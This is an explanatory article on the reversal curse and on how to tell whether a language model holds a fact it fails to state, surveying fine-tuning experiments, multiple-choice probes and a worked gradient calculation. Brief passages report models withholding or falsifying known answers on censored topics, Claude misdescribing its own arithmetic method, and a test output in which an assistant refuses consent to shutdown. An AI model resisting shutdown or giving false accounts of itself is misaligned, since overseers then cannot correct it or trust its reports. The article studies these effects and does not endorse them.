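# Knowledge a language model holds but cannot state when asked directly

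## What it means to hold knowledge and fail to state it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and can then answer questions about much of what those texts contained. But a model can retain a fact from training well enough to repeat it or act on it in some settings and still fail to give it when asked directly, that is, with no hints or worked examples in the prompt.

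*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but did not come up with Tom Cruise when asked for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Whether the model knew the fact and could not say it depends on what "knew" means for a language model, and on which of several different things went wrong with the second answer.

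### Where a model's information sits

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, to make the token that came next in the training text more likely. A sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother therefore trains the model to produce her name after his. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same question can get different answers, so researchers ask it many times and count how often each answer appears.

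A model can answer from information in its weights or in its prompt. Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, show that the model can name Pfeiffer's son when the sentence about Cruise's mother is in the prompt, but not when that sentence was only in its training documents. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this systematically with statements about invented celebrities. They found near-perfect reversal when the statements were in the prompt and almost none when the model had learned them through simple training. The model can therefore reverse a sentence, but it has trouble retrieving what its weights contain.

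After the first long round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers fine-tune too, because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. If they invent a fact and train the model on it, they know when the fact was introduced and in what words. Many of them train only an adapter. In the usual version, LoRA, the original weight matrix *W* stays frozen and training changes two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the adapted layer as *h* = (*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*)*x*, where *x* is the layer's input, α is a scaling constant and *r* is the rank, which sets how thin *A* and *B* are. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 1 means training about 8,000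 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Because the original weights do not change, an experimenter can remove the adapter and compare the model with and without it.

Many models produce written reasoning, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it can write down a fact stored in its weights and then use that fact in its answer. Evans's primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. With written reasoning, the model notes that she was born in 1989 and then looks for that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. Without it, the model has to combine the two facts internally, which Evans calls out-of-context reasoning. A result found without written reasoning may disappear when the model can write first, so it is important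 to know whether an experiment allowed it.

### Signs that a model holds a fact

Nobody can read a list of facts directly from a model, so the claim that it holds a fact has to rest on observable signs. One sign is that the model reproduces the fact in a setting that resembles training. For example, a tester can give the model the opening of an encyclopedia article, cut off just before a name that the passage does not give away, and check whether the model supplies the name. If it does, it must have drawn on its weights. A wrong completion is less informative, because chat models have learned to answer questions and may continue the sentence in some other sensible way.

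A model may also act on a fact it does not state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to play the party game Taboo, giving hints to a secret word without saying it. To check that the models had learned the word, the researchers collected 1,000 responses in which a model had to give an obvious hint, and had GPT-4 rate each one from 0 to 100 for how closely it related to the word. They did the same with a model without this training that had the word in its prompt. Hints that consistently point to the right word are hard to explain unless the word is in the weights in some form.

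Recognition is weaker evidence of knowledge. A model that cannot produce an answer may still pick it from a list, but guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the list supplies the answer that the model failed to produce. The score is not much evidence unless it is clearly above chance over many questions.

Finally, a model may be able to state a fact only after written reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that were otherwise practically out of reach, even to simple questions that required no intermediate steps. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the repeated phrase "Let me think", accuracy on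 one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, which seem to have prompted the right answer. Writing down facts can also mislead the model, since reasoning that contained invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer. A correct answer after reasoning does not always mean that the model had stored that answer, because it may have worked it out from other information.

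How many of these signs count as knowing depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared five definitions from philosophy and found that much research on language models had accepted one correct completion as enough. This is a weak test, because a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a rewording of the same sentence with Hamburg. A much stricter definition requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from the fact, which no experiment could check in full.

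A rival approach looks at the model's internal states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The researchers computed the score once from the model's output probabilities and once with a simple classifier that reads its internal activations. Across three small open models, measured knowledge was higher with the internal score, by 40% on average. For 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had trained the classifier on about 2,000 other questions to spot correct answers, so the result shows that the activations carry information about correctness and leaves open whether the model itself can use it.

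### Encoded and known

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned the behavioural signs into a pair of definitions that work for any model one can question. They take a fact from a Wikipedia page, for instance that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and put several questions about it to the model, eight times each. The grade of a question *q* is

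*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

leaving out replies that a grader cannot call either way. A model **encodes** the fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for *at least one* priming task. There are two such tasks. In one, the model continues the original passage from just before the answer; in the other, it reads the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. A model **knows** the fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for *every* question about it. There are four of these, two that follow the order of the source text (forward questions) and two that run against it (reverse questions), each in a different wording. Calderon and colleagues test encoding without written reasoning, so as not to count an answer that the model inferred, and test knowing both with and without.

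By this standard, knowing a fact requires being able to state it in both directions. A model that can say where Oasis first played, but not which band first played at the Boardwalk, does not know the fact, though it may well encode it. In the same sense, GPT-4 did not know who Tom Cruise's mother was.

The standard for knowing a fact is deliberately stricter than the standard for encoding it. Suppose a model passes each task or question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will then encode 99% of facts, since it needs only one success in two, but know only 66%, since it needs four out of four. A model's results on real questions about the same fact are correlated to some extent, so the true effect is smaller. Still, the definitions alone would produce some of the gap between "encoded" and "known", even if no question were harder than another.

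A model may not store a single fact that both the forward and reverse questions can reach. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with methods that do produce correct reversals, and found signs that the weights store the forward and reverse versions separately. If that holds more widely, a model that fails the reverse question has in a sense never learned the reverse. Calderon and colleagues interpret their own results differently, because their models could recognise reverse answers among options about as well as forward ones. It seems safest to use "encoded" to mean that the model's behaviour shows the fact in at least one setting, and to leave open how the weights store it.

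### Four reasons for a failed answer

When a model gives a wrong answer or none, it may never have learned the fact. A model that lacks a fact doesn't always produce "I don't know," because that response depends on more than whether the fact was learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to decline, until a signal for familiar names switches it off. The signal can still fire when the name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, and the model then makes something up.

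Or the model learned the fact and this question does not reach it, as probably happened with Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

A third possibility is that the model can reach the fact but withholds it because its training discouraged the answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models from China often state falsehoods about censored political subjects but occasionally answer correctly. Berglund and colleagues considered this possibility for their own example, since OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals. They therefore also tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

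Finally, the model may have misread the question. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?", which GPT-4 could get wrong by taking an even month to be one with an even number of days, even though it might know that the month was August. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) broadens the idea, treating any answer given without sufficient knowledge as an answer to a different question. That may help in building models that abstain, but it removes the distinction between misreading and ignorance, which an auditor needs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety training. To study ambiguity, it makes clear questions ambiguous, for example by removing the year or edition number that determines the answer. According to *Knowing but Not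 Showing* (2026), models can recognise a question as ambiguous when the task is to classify it, but rarely mention the ambiguity when the task is to answer.

Each pair of reasons calls for a different check.

| Which of the two? | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|
| Never learned, or not reached | Supply the source passage up to the answer, or offer options. Success well above guessing means the model learned the fact. |
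| Never learned, or withheld | Ask many times and outside the usual chat format. Correct details that are hard to guess, even rare ones, point to withholding. |
| Never learned, or misread | Spell out the intended meaning. A correct answer points to misreading. |
| Not reached, or withheld | Vary the direction of the question and the sensitivity of the topic separately, and see which one the failures follow. |
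| Not reached, or misread | Have the model restate the question first. An accurate restatement and a wrong answer point to a fact not reached. |
| Withheld, or misread | Use the same wording about a harmless subject. If the model copes there, the wording was not the problem. |

The row on facts not reached and questions misread omits written reasoning because it can fix both problems, so it doesn't show which one occurred. Rewording distinguishes them better. Calderon and colleagues screened their questions for ambiguity and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, so when rewording a question does produce the right answer, the model more likely misread the original. "Never learned" is always a conclusion by default, because even many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, whereas a single success can show that the model holds the fact.

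### Facts about the world and facts about the model

The examples so far concerned facts about the world, which a researcher can look up. Models also have tendencies of their own, and an auditor may care more about those. Bozoukov and colleagues, following earlier work, fine-tuned a model to choose risky gambles over safe rewards and then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety. The training examples showed the choices, but Evans notes that in the original experiment they never contained the word "risk".

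These signs that a model holds a fact work poorly when the fact is about the model itself. The definition of "encoded" can't be applied, because there is no source passage to prime the model with. Acting on the fact isn't evidence either. A model that picks risky gambles has that tendency, but it need not contain the information that it does, much as a person can have an accent without being aware of it. Anthropic found an example in arithmetic. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, but when asked how it did this, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

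A model's self-report, a statement it makes about itself, may be correct even if the model has no special access to its own states. Someone who reads a thermometer and announces that they have a fever has reported correctly on their own body, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ask whether models have knowledge of themselves that is neither in their training data nor inferable from it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require that the model learn about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The comparison with a third party matters in practice, because Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models' descriptions of their own behavior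 hardly predicted how they behaved, and that answers to questions about AI assistants in general predicted it at least as well.

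## Fine-tuning on invented facts: the reversal curse

GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, seems to come from word order, but nobody outside OpenAI can check which order its training text used. Cruise's mother also goes by more than one name, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues agreed in an online discussion of their paper that they should have highlighted a different example. Invented facts avoid both problems because the experimenter chooses the names and the word order. If a model trained on these facts answers questions that follow the order but fails on questions that reverse it, the order is probably the cause. This failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that name B and ask for A, is called the reversal curse.

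### The founding experiment

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired each name with a description at random. Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They meant each description to fit only one person, so that a reverse question would have one right answer.

The researchers divided 90 such facts into three subsets of 30. Every sentence in the name-first subset gave the name before the description, and the description-first subset reversed that order. The third subset gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements can run either way. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each of its assigned orders, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all of them, then tested the one-order facts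 with ten new wordings in each direction. The models always picked the most probable token, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Order in training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% score is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The reverse scores are worse than chance, since random guessing among 30 candidates would be right about 3.3% of the time.

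A replication by Lampinen and colleagues helps explain this. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities and compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and three wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about at chance, which confirms that it had no prior information about these people. Afterwards it always favoured names that had followed a description somewhere in training, whatever description the question contained. It had learned which names tend to come after descriptions, and the right answers were not among them. A score of zero therefore partly reflects competition from other names, and does not show whether the model learned anything about the reverse direction.

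### Looking for a trace in the probabilities

A wrong answer shows only that some other continuation was more probable than the right one. If fine-tuning had raised the right name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the effect would be large, but the model would still answer with a different name and accuracy would still be zero.

Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities themselves. For each name-first fact, with name *n* and description *d*, they took the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to *n* after a prompt containing *d*, and averaged it over the ten wordings. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name, *n*ᵣ. If training on "*n* is *d*" had carried over to the reverse direction even slightly, the difference

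log *P*(*n* | *d*) − log *P*(*n*ᵣ | *d*)

should on average be above zero.

They ran this test on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, with three training runs for each size. Neither a test for a difference in means nor a test for any difference between the two distributions showed a significant result in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Both names typically had a log-probability of around −10.5, or about a 1 in 36,000 chance.

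This test gives much better evidence than a wrong answer, since it would have picked up many partial successes that accuracy misses. The result also means that an auditor who suspects a model holds a fact would find no sign of it by asking the reverse question, even if they could read the model's output probabilities as well as its answers.

With only 30 pairs in each run, the test could miss a modest effect, such as a doubling of the probability. But training on facts that put the description first made the right name the model's first choice 96.7% of the time, so any reverse effect must be tiny by comparison. Another limit is that the random names came from the fine-tuning set. If some of them had followed descriptions in training, the model would already have been more likely to produce them, which could hide a small gain for the right name.

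A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by keeping the name fixed and changing the description. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-7b on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington. They used prompt tuning, which trains only some extra input placed before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After training, the model gave her name about the same probability following other people's descriptions as following her own. The experiment tested only one fact and used an unusual training method, but its result supports the same conclusion.

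A blog post reported an apparent counterexample in which GPT-3.5 could sometimes learn the reverse of an invented fact if the fact was about Tom Cruise. Berglund and colleagues replied that the training data contained only that one name, so the model may have become more likely to output "Tom Cruise" in general, not just after the right description. According to one reader of the post, the method did not work for Uriah Hawthorne.

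### What failed to help

Berglund and colleagues tried to overturn their negative result by looking for a setup in which a model would infer the reverse without training on any document that put B before A. Training on reversed text didn't count, because it gives the model the missing direction, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Paraphrases did not help either, although some of the same researchers had earlier found that paraphrases help models generalise from a fact. In a bigger version of the experiment, with 100 facts in each subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact, the smallest GPT-3 correctly answered 99.9% of forward questions about description-first facts and none of the reverse questions.

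The most promising remedy was to include a subset of facts in both orders. People who learn that a few dozen statements of the same kind are reversible will expect the next one to be reversible too. The models did not generalise this way, and a shortage of examples was not the cause. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 made-up facts, giving all but 200 of them in both orders. With ordinary next-token training, the model still reversed almost none of the remaining 200. Changing the training objective or the data can help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to 50%.

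Berglund and colleagues also used instructions to test whether the curse depended on statements of the form "A is B". They collected 1,100 questions with fixed answers, such as "Charlotte's Web" for a question about a favourite childhood book. One dataset contained instructions of the form "Answer *Q* with *A*", and the other used "Answer with *A* when you see *Q*". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model could learn what the instructions meant. They then tested whether the model correctly answered the other 100 questions, for which it had seen only the instructions.

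Llama-1 models of three sizes gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably luck, since a model can sometimes guess the right answer by choosing one that suits the question. Both instructions ask for the same thing, and the answer-first version even states when to do it. The problem therefore extends from facts to behaviour, since a model can learn an instruction and still not follow it because the instruction gave the answer before the question.

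### The same facts in the prompt

The models could reverse a statement when it was in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed four sizes of GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave each a fact and asked for it in the other direction. Three of the sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

That test is easy because the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues got their near-perfect reversals on a harder version, with the entire dataset in the prompt, so the model had to find the right celebrity among many.

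### When a list of options helps

A prompt can also help a model state a fact without containing that fact. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund's name-first and description-first sentences, leaving out the facts given in both orders. They then asked about every celebrity in both directions, once as an open question and once as a multiple-choice question with four options from the same subset. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

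| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The open questions reproduced the reversal curse. The researchers scored answers by word overlap with the correct one, so a few percent can come from incidental shared words. When given four options, models that almost never produced the name of a name-first celebrity on open questions picked it about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For description-first facts, the options lowered accuracy. One fine-tuned Llama-2 model correctly named Uriah Hawthorne when asked outright who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but chose Leona Hargrove from a list of four names that included his.

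To find out why, Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually began with a name, even when the question gave a description. On the description-first facts, every model did this in at least 70% of its responses. In one example, the model started from Xavier Pendleton, credited him with "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him. Lin and colleagues call this a thinking bias, meaning that models start from names when they retrieve facts about people. The bias may come from how people usually write. Of the Wikipedia sentences with people's names that Lin's team analysed, about 77% had a name as the subject.

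This explains both halves of the table. A model that has learned name-first facts can go through the four listed names, recall each one's description in the direction it learned, and compare it with the question. A model that has learned description-first facts can't do this, because training never taught it to go from those names to descriptions.

Lin and colleagues interpret the success on name-first facts more generously, as evidence that models can grasp that A and B are the same and that the problem lies in recalling facts backwards. They argue that the co-occurrence of a name and a description in training can't fully explain the success, because the description-first pairs co-occurred too and the models failed on them. This is a good argument against co-occurrence, but it doesn't rule out forward recall from each option, which predicts the same results and needs no grasp of symmetry.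 The experiment does establish that the model had stored the name-first facts in a form it could not retrieve from a description alone.

The pattern is fairly robust. It held for two models with 70 billion weights, for invented book titles and plots instead of people, and for names lengthened to about 20 tokens to make them as long as the descriptions. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three left the multiple-choice scores near chance. Adding worked multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved the answers about those people only.

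Written reasoning had mixed effects. On name-first facts, it raised accuracy to at least 96% for three of the four models when the question gave the name, but lowered accuracy for all four when the question gave the description, in one case from 72.3% to 33.0%. On description-first facts, three models improved from under 30% to between 42% and 48% when the question gave the description, perhaps because writing sometimes let them retrieve the fact in the order they had learned it.

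The Uriah Hawthorne result is awkward for an auditor because it shows that a model can fail to recognise, in a multiple-choice test, an answer that it gives correctly when asked outright. Multiple choice often reveals knowledge that a model fails to produce unaided, as Calderon and colleagues found with reverse questions about real facts. But a poor multiple-choice score isn't enough to conclude that a model never learned a fact.

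### Whether the model has inferred more than it writes

Language models learn to predict what people write, which isn't always what is true or what logically follows. A model might have deduced that B is A but not output it, because people would be unlikely to write that sentence in that context. Berglund and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that no test of outputs can directly establish what a model has deduced.

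Berglund and colleagues reply that the models also fail as predictors of text. People vary the order of their sentences, so if one document contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", a sentence that begins with the film is more likely to end with her name than with the name of someone unconnected with the film. A good predictor would have learned this regularity from its large training data, and would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after learning the original. The likelihood test found no such rise. They call this a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model has not learned how to learn from statements of this kind.

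The objection would explain why a model ranks the right name second or tenth, but it less easily explains why the right name is no more probable than any other. An inference could still exist in the network without affecting the output in any of these tests, but the evidence for it would have to come from something other than the model's answers.

A related objection is that "A is B" often can't be reversed. An apple is red, for example, but red is not the apple. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" is only shorthand in this research, and that swapping the two sides can produce a statement the original doesn't support. On this view, it is reasonable for a model not to reverse a sentence until it has learned the relation. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Berglund's descriptions, because each fits only one person.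 Even a model that doesn't fully reverse such sentences should have raised the probability of the right name a little.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the complaint more directly. They trained small models from scratch on invented families, which let them control everything the models learned about words such as "father" and "son". For some families, the text contained only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". Asked who A's son was, the best models gave B more than 95% of the time, although no sentence had called B a son. This question kept the order of the training sentence, with A given and B to be supplied. When the models were given B and asked for A, accuracy dropped substantially. So a model can understand that a relation has an inverse and still be unable to retrieve a fact in the reverse order.

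### How far the results reach

The design's strength is that the experimenters wrote the facts, so they can rule out that the model never saw a fact in training, that it saw the fact in the other order, or that its developers trained it not to discuss the person. The forward scores show that the model learned the sentence, and the in-prompt scores show that it can reverse a sentence given in the prompt. The failure therefore lies in getting from the stored sentence to the reverse answer.

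Fine-tuning on invented facts is less realistic than ordinary training. The original experiment used 90 facts in isolated sentences, added to models that had finished their main training. One participant in the online discussion predicted that order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were part of a strong model's main training. Berglund and colleagues expected much the same result as from fine-tuning. They cited estimates by researchers at Anthropic that training documents in the same order as the question influence a model's output far more than documents in the opposite order. Results from models that Zhu and Coda-Forno trained from scratch also support this expectation, though these models were small and learned from artificial text.

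Whether a fact is isolated seems to matter more. Lampinen and colleagues invented 110 connected categories of animals and objects, gave everything nonsense names, and described them in short encyclopedia-style articles. Fine-tuning on these articles let the model reverse some facts, at a rate above chance but well below its rate with the articles in its prompt. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to get from eagles to birds. Most real facts have related facts like this, and many appear in both orders somewhere, so a model's failures on invented celebrities probably overstate how often it fails on well-known people.

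The models in the original experiment, GPT-3 and Llama-1, are also long out of date. Later replications suggest that age alone doesn't explain the failure, since Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3-70B showed it in 2024 and 2025, as did Gemma-3 4B in April 2026. But none of these models is close to the strongest of late 2026, and Gemma-3 4B, the newest of them, is also one of the smallest.

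## Why training in one direction leaves the other out

The reversal curse follows from the way next-token training changes a model's weights. The effect appears even in a model simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers can use the methods that remove the curse to check whether real models fail for the same reason.

### One training step, worked by hand

Imagine a language in which every text consists of two names. The model reads the first name and predicts the second. Each name has two vectors (lists of numbers): *v*, which the model uses when it reads the name, and *u*, which it uses when it scores the name as a possible answer. A matrix of weights, *W*, connects the two. The score of answer *y* after input *x*, called its logit, is

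logit(*y* | *x*) = *u*(*y*) · *W v*(*x*).

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

Training on the text "A B" moves *W* in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of B after A. A step of size η changes *W* by

η (*u*(B) − *ū*) *v*(A)ᵀ,

where *ū* is the mean prediction, that is, the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer after A. Putting the new *W* into the first formula shows how far any logit moves:

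change in logit(*y* | *x*) = η × [*u*(*y*) · (*u*(B) − *ū*)] × [*v*(*x*) · *v*(A)].

The forward question has A as its input, so the last bracket is the squared length of *v*(A). The reverse question has B as its input, so the last bracket is the dot product *v*(B) · *v*(A). This measures how closely the two vectors align, and it is close to zero for unrelated names.

Suppose there are 1,000 names, whose vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. *W* starts at zero, so every answer has a probability of 0.1%. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.016 in size, and is negative as often as positive. Taking it as +0.016 throughout, one large step (η = 10) has these effects:

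| | Answer bracket | Input bracket | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B after A | 0.999 | 1 | +9.99 | 96% |
| A after B | 0.015 | 0.016 | +0.002 | 0.1002% |

If one of the two dot products were negative, the reverse logit would fall slightly instead. This is consistent with the likelihood test on invented celebrities, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

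The problem would remain even if the names had similar vectors. If both dot products were 0.5, the step would raise the logit of A after B by about 2.5 and that of B after B by about 5, so the model would mostly learn to repeat B. Training the name vectors along with *W* doesn't obviously help, because a step on "A B" never changes *v*(B), the vector the model has to start from to answer the reverse question.

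### From one step to a full course of training

A single step leaves open whether the model could pick up the reverse over a long training run, especially if it sees many other facts in both orders. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that it does not for nearly the same model, with one fixed random vector per name. Their training data contained every pair in both orders except one, which appeared only forwards. Write *L* for the average loss on the training data (the loss is minus the log of the right answer's probability) and *R* for the loss on the missing reverse. Then with high probability, throughout training,

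*R*(now) / *R*(start) ≥ (*L*(now) / *L*(start))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, training that cuts *L* to a thousandth of its starting value leaves *R* at 93% or more of where it began. The pairs seen in both orders don't help because each of them trains its own part of *W*.

Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. Transformers are the networks behind most current language models. Under simplifying assumptions, including one-token names and weights that start at zero, the probability of the trained sentences approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed sentences stays at or below chance. Real models have many layers, so the researchers also trained a 24-layer network of GPT-2's design on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. It predicted the 60 sentences left out of training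 no better than chance.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the same failure in terms of probability. For any two tokens,

*P*(A, B) = *P*(A) *P*(B | A) = *P*(B) *P*(A | B).

The products *P*(A)*P*(B | A) and *P*(B)*P*(A | B) are equal for true probabilities, but a model trained left to right on text where A comes before B learns only *P*(A) and *P*(B | A). Nothing in its training makes its estimates of *P*(B) and *P*(A | B) consistent with those. The probability of a text of *D* tokens can be factored in *D*! ways, one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted, and next-token training fits only one of them. On this view, the reversal curse is a special case of a wider problem, since a model may do badly on any question that needs a different order from the one it trained on.

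### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) independently found the reversal curse in models they trained from scratch. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name and giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained the models on every biography but on questions and answers about only half of the people, then tested them on the other half.

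Models struggled even with forward questions, which follow the order of the text, when each person had a single biography. Models that learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards answered 9.7% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 96.6% when each person had five biographies in different words with the sentences shuffled. A model can therefore memorise a text and still be unable to answer an ordinary question about it. Varied text seems to tie each detail more closely to the person's name.

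Variety did not help with reverse questions. Accuracy was near zero on all ten kinds, including one that gave every detail in the biography and asked only for the person's first name. It stayed near zero when training included the questions from the start, and in later runs with models 5.5 times larger and 50 times as much data. It rose only when the biographies put some of the details before the name.

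The models also failed on questions that didn't involve reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li chose models that could give almost anyone's birth date and major, then fine-tuned them to answer simple questions about those facts, such as whether a person was born in an even month. For questions about majors, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary rank. The table shows accuracy on new people after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

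| Question | Guessing | Answer given outright | Fact written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of five groups is the major in? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Does one person's major rank above another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How far apart are the two majors' ranks? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

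Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently perform even one step of reasoning on a stored fact without writing it down. The models did learn to classify months, but they needed 10,000 examples to reach 76% accuracy on a task with only 12 cases. They learned almost nothing on the tasks involving majors, and after 2.5 million examples their comparisons of two majors were still close to guessing.

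The hand calculation suggests that writing a fact out helps by making it an input the model can use. Training on biographies links a name to "Communications", and the fine-tuning examples could link "Communications" to a group or rank. But the model can use the second link only after it has written "Communications". Practice at writing the fact out did not carry over to answering without it. Models whose fine-tuning examples included the fact half of the time scored 34.2% on the five groups of majors when they had to answer without writing the fact first.

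Retrieval also has to start at the right place. A model could give a full date such as October 2, 1996, and still fail when asked only for the year, because in training the year had always followed the month and day.

Commercial models showed the same pattern. In a later version of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4 gave the birthdays of 99% of 4,779 celebrities but was right only 50.7% of the time about whether the month was even. They found similar failures in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B as late as October 2024. But GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This worked because Bible texts print numbers both before and after verses, so the model had learned to recall a verse's number from its text as well as its text from its number.

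### Evidence from ordinary pretraining

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for an effect of word order in models with up to 52 billion weights trained on ordinary text. An influence function estimates how much more probable an output would be if the training data had contained one more copy of a given text. Roughly, it measures how well the weight change produced by training on the text agrees with the weight change that would make the output more likely, with a correction for the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In the two-name model, without that correction, the influence of "A B" on "B A" is again proportional to *v*(A) · *v*(B).

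"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that a training text's influence on a model's output fell to near zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the test example. Larger models generalised more abstractly but were still sensitive to order. One test output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, they shared its theme, and the most influential was a science-fiction scene about a ship's computer named Hal.

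The study by Grosse and colleagues provides the most realistic evidence that the order in which a fact is stated matters during pretraining, but the evidence is indirect. They searched only part of the training data and considered only the weights in the feed-forward parts of the network. Their method also estimates small changes around the finished model, so it could miss a reorganisation during training that let the model use a fact in both directions.

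### Reversed training text

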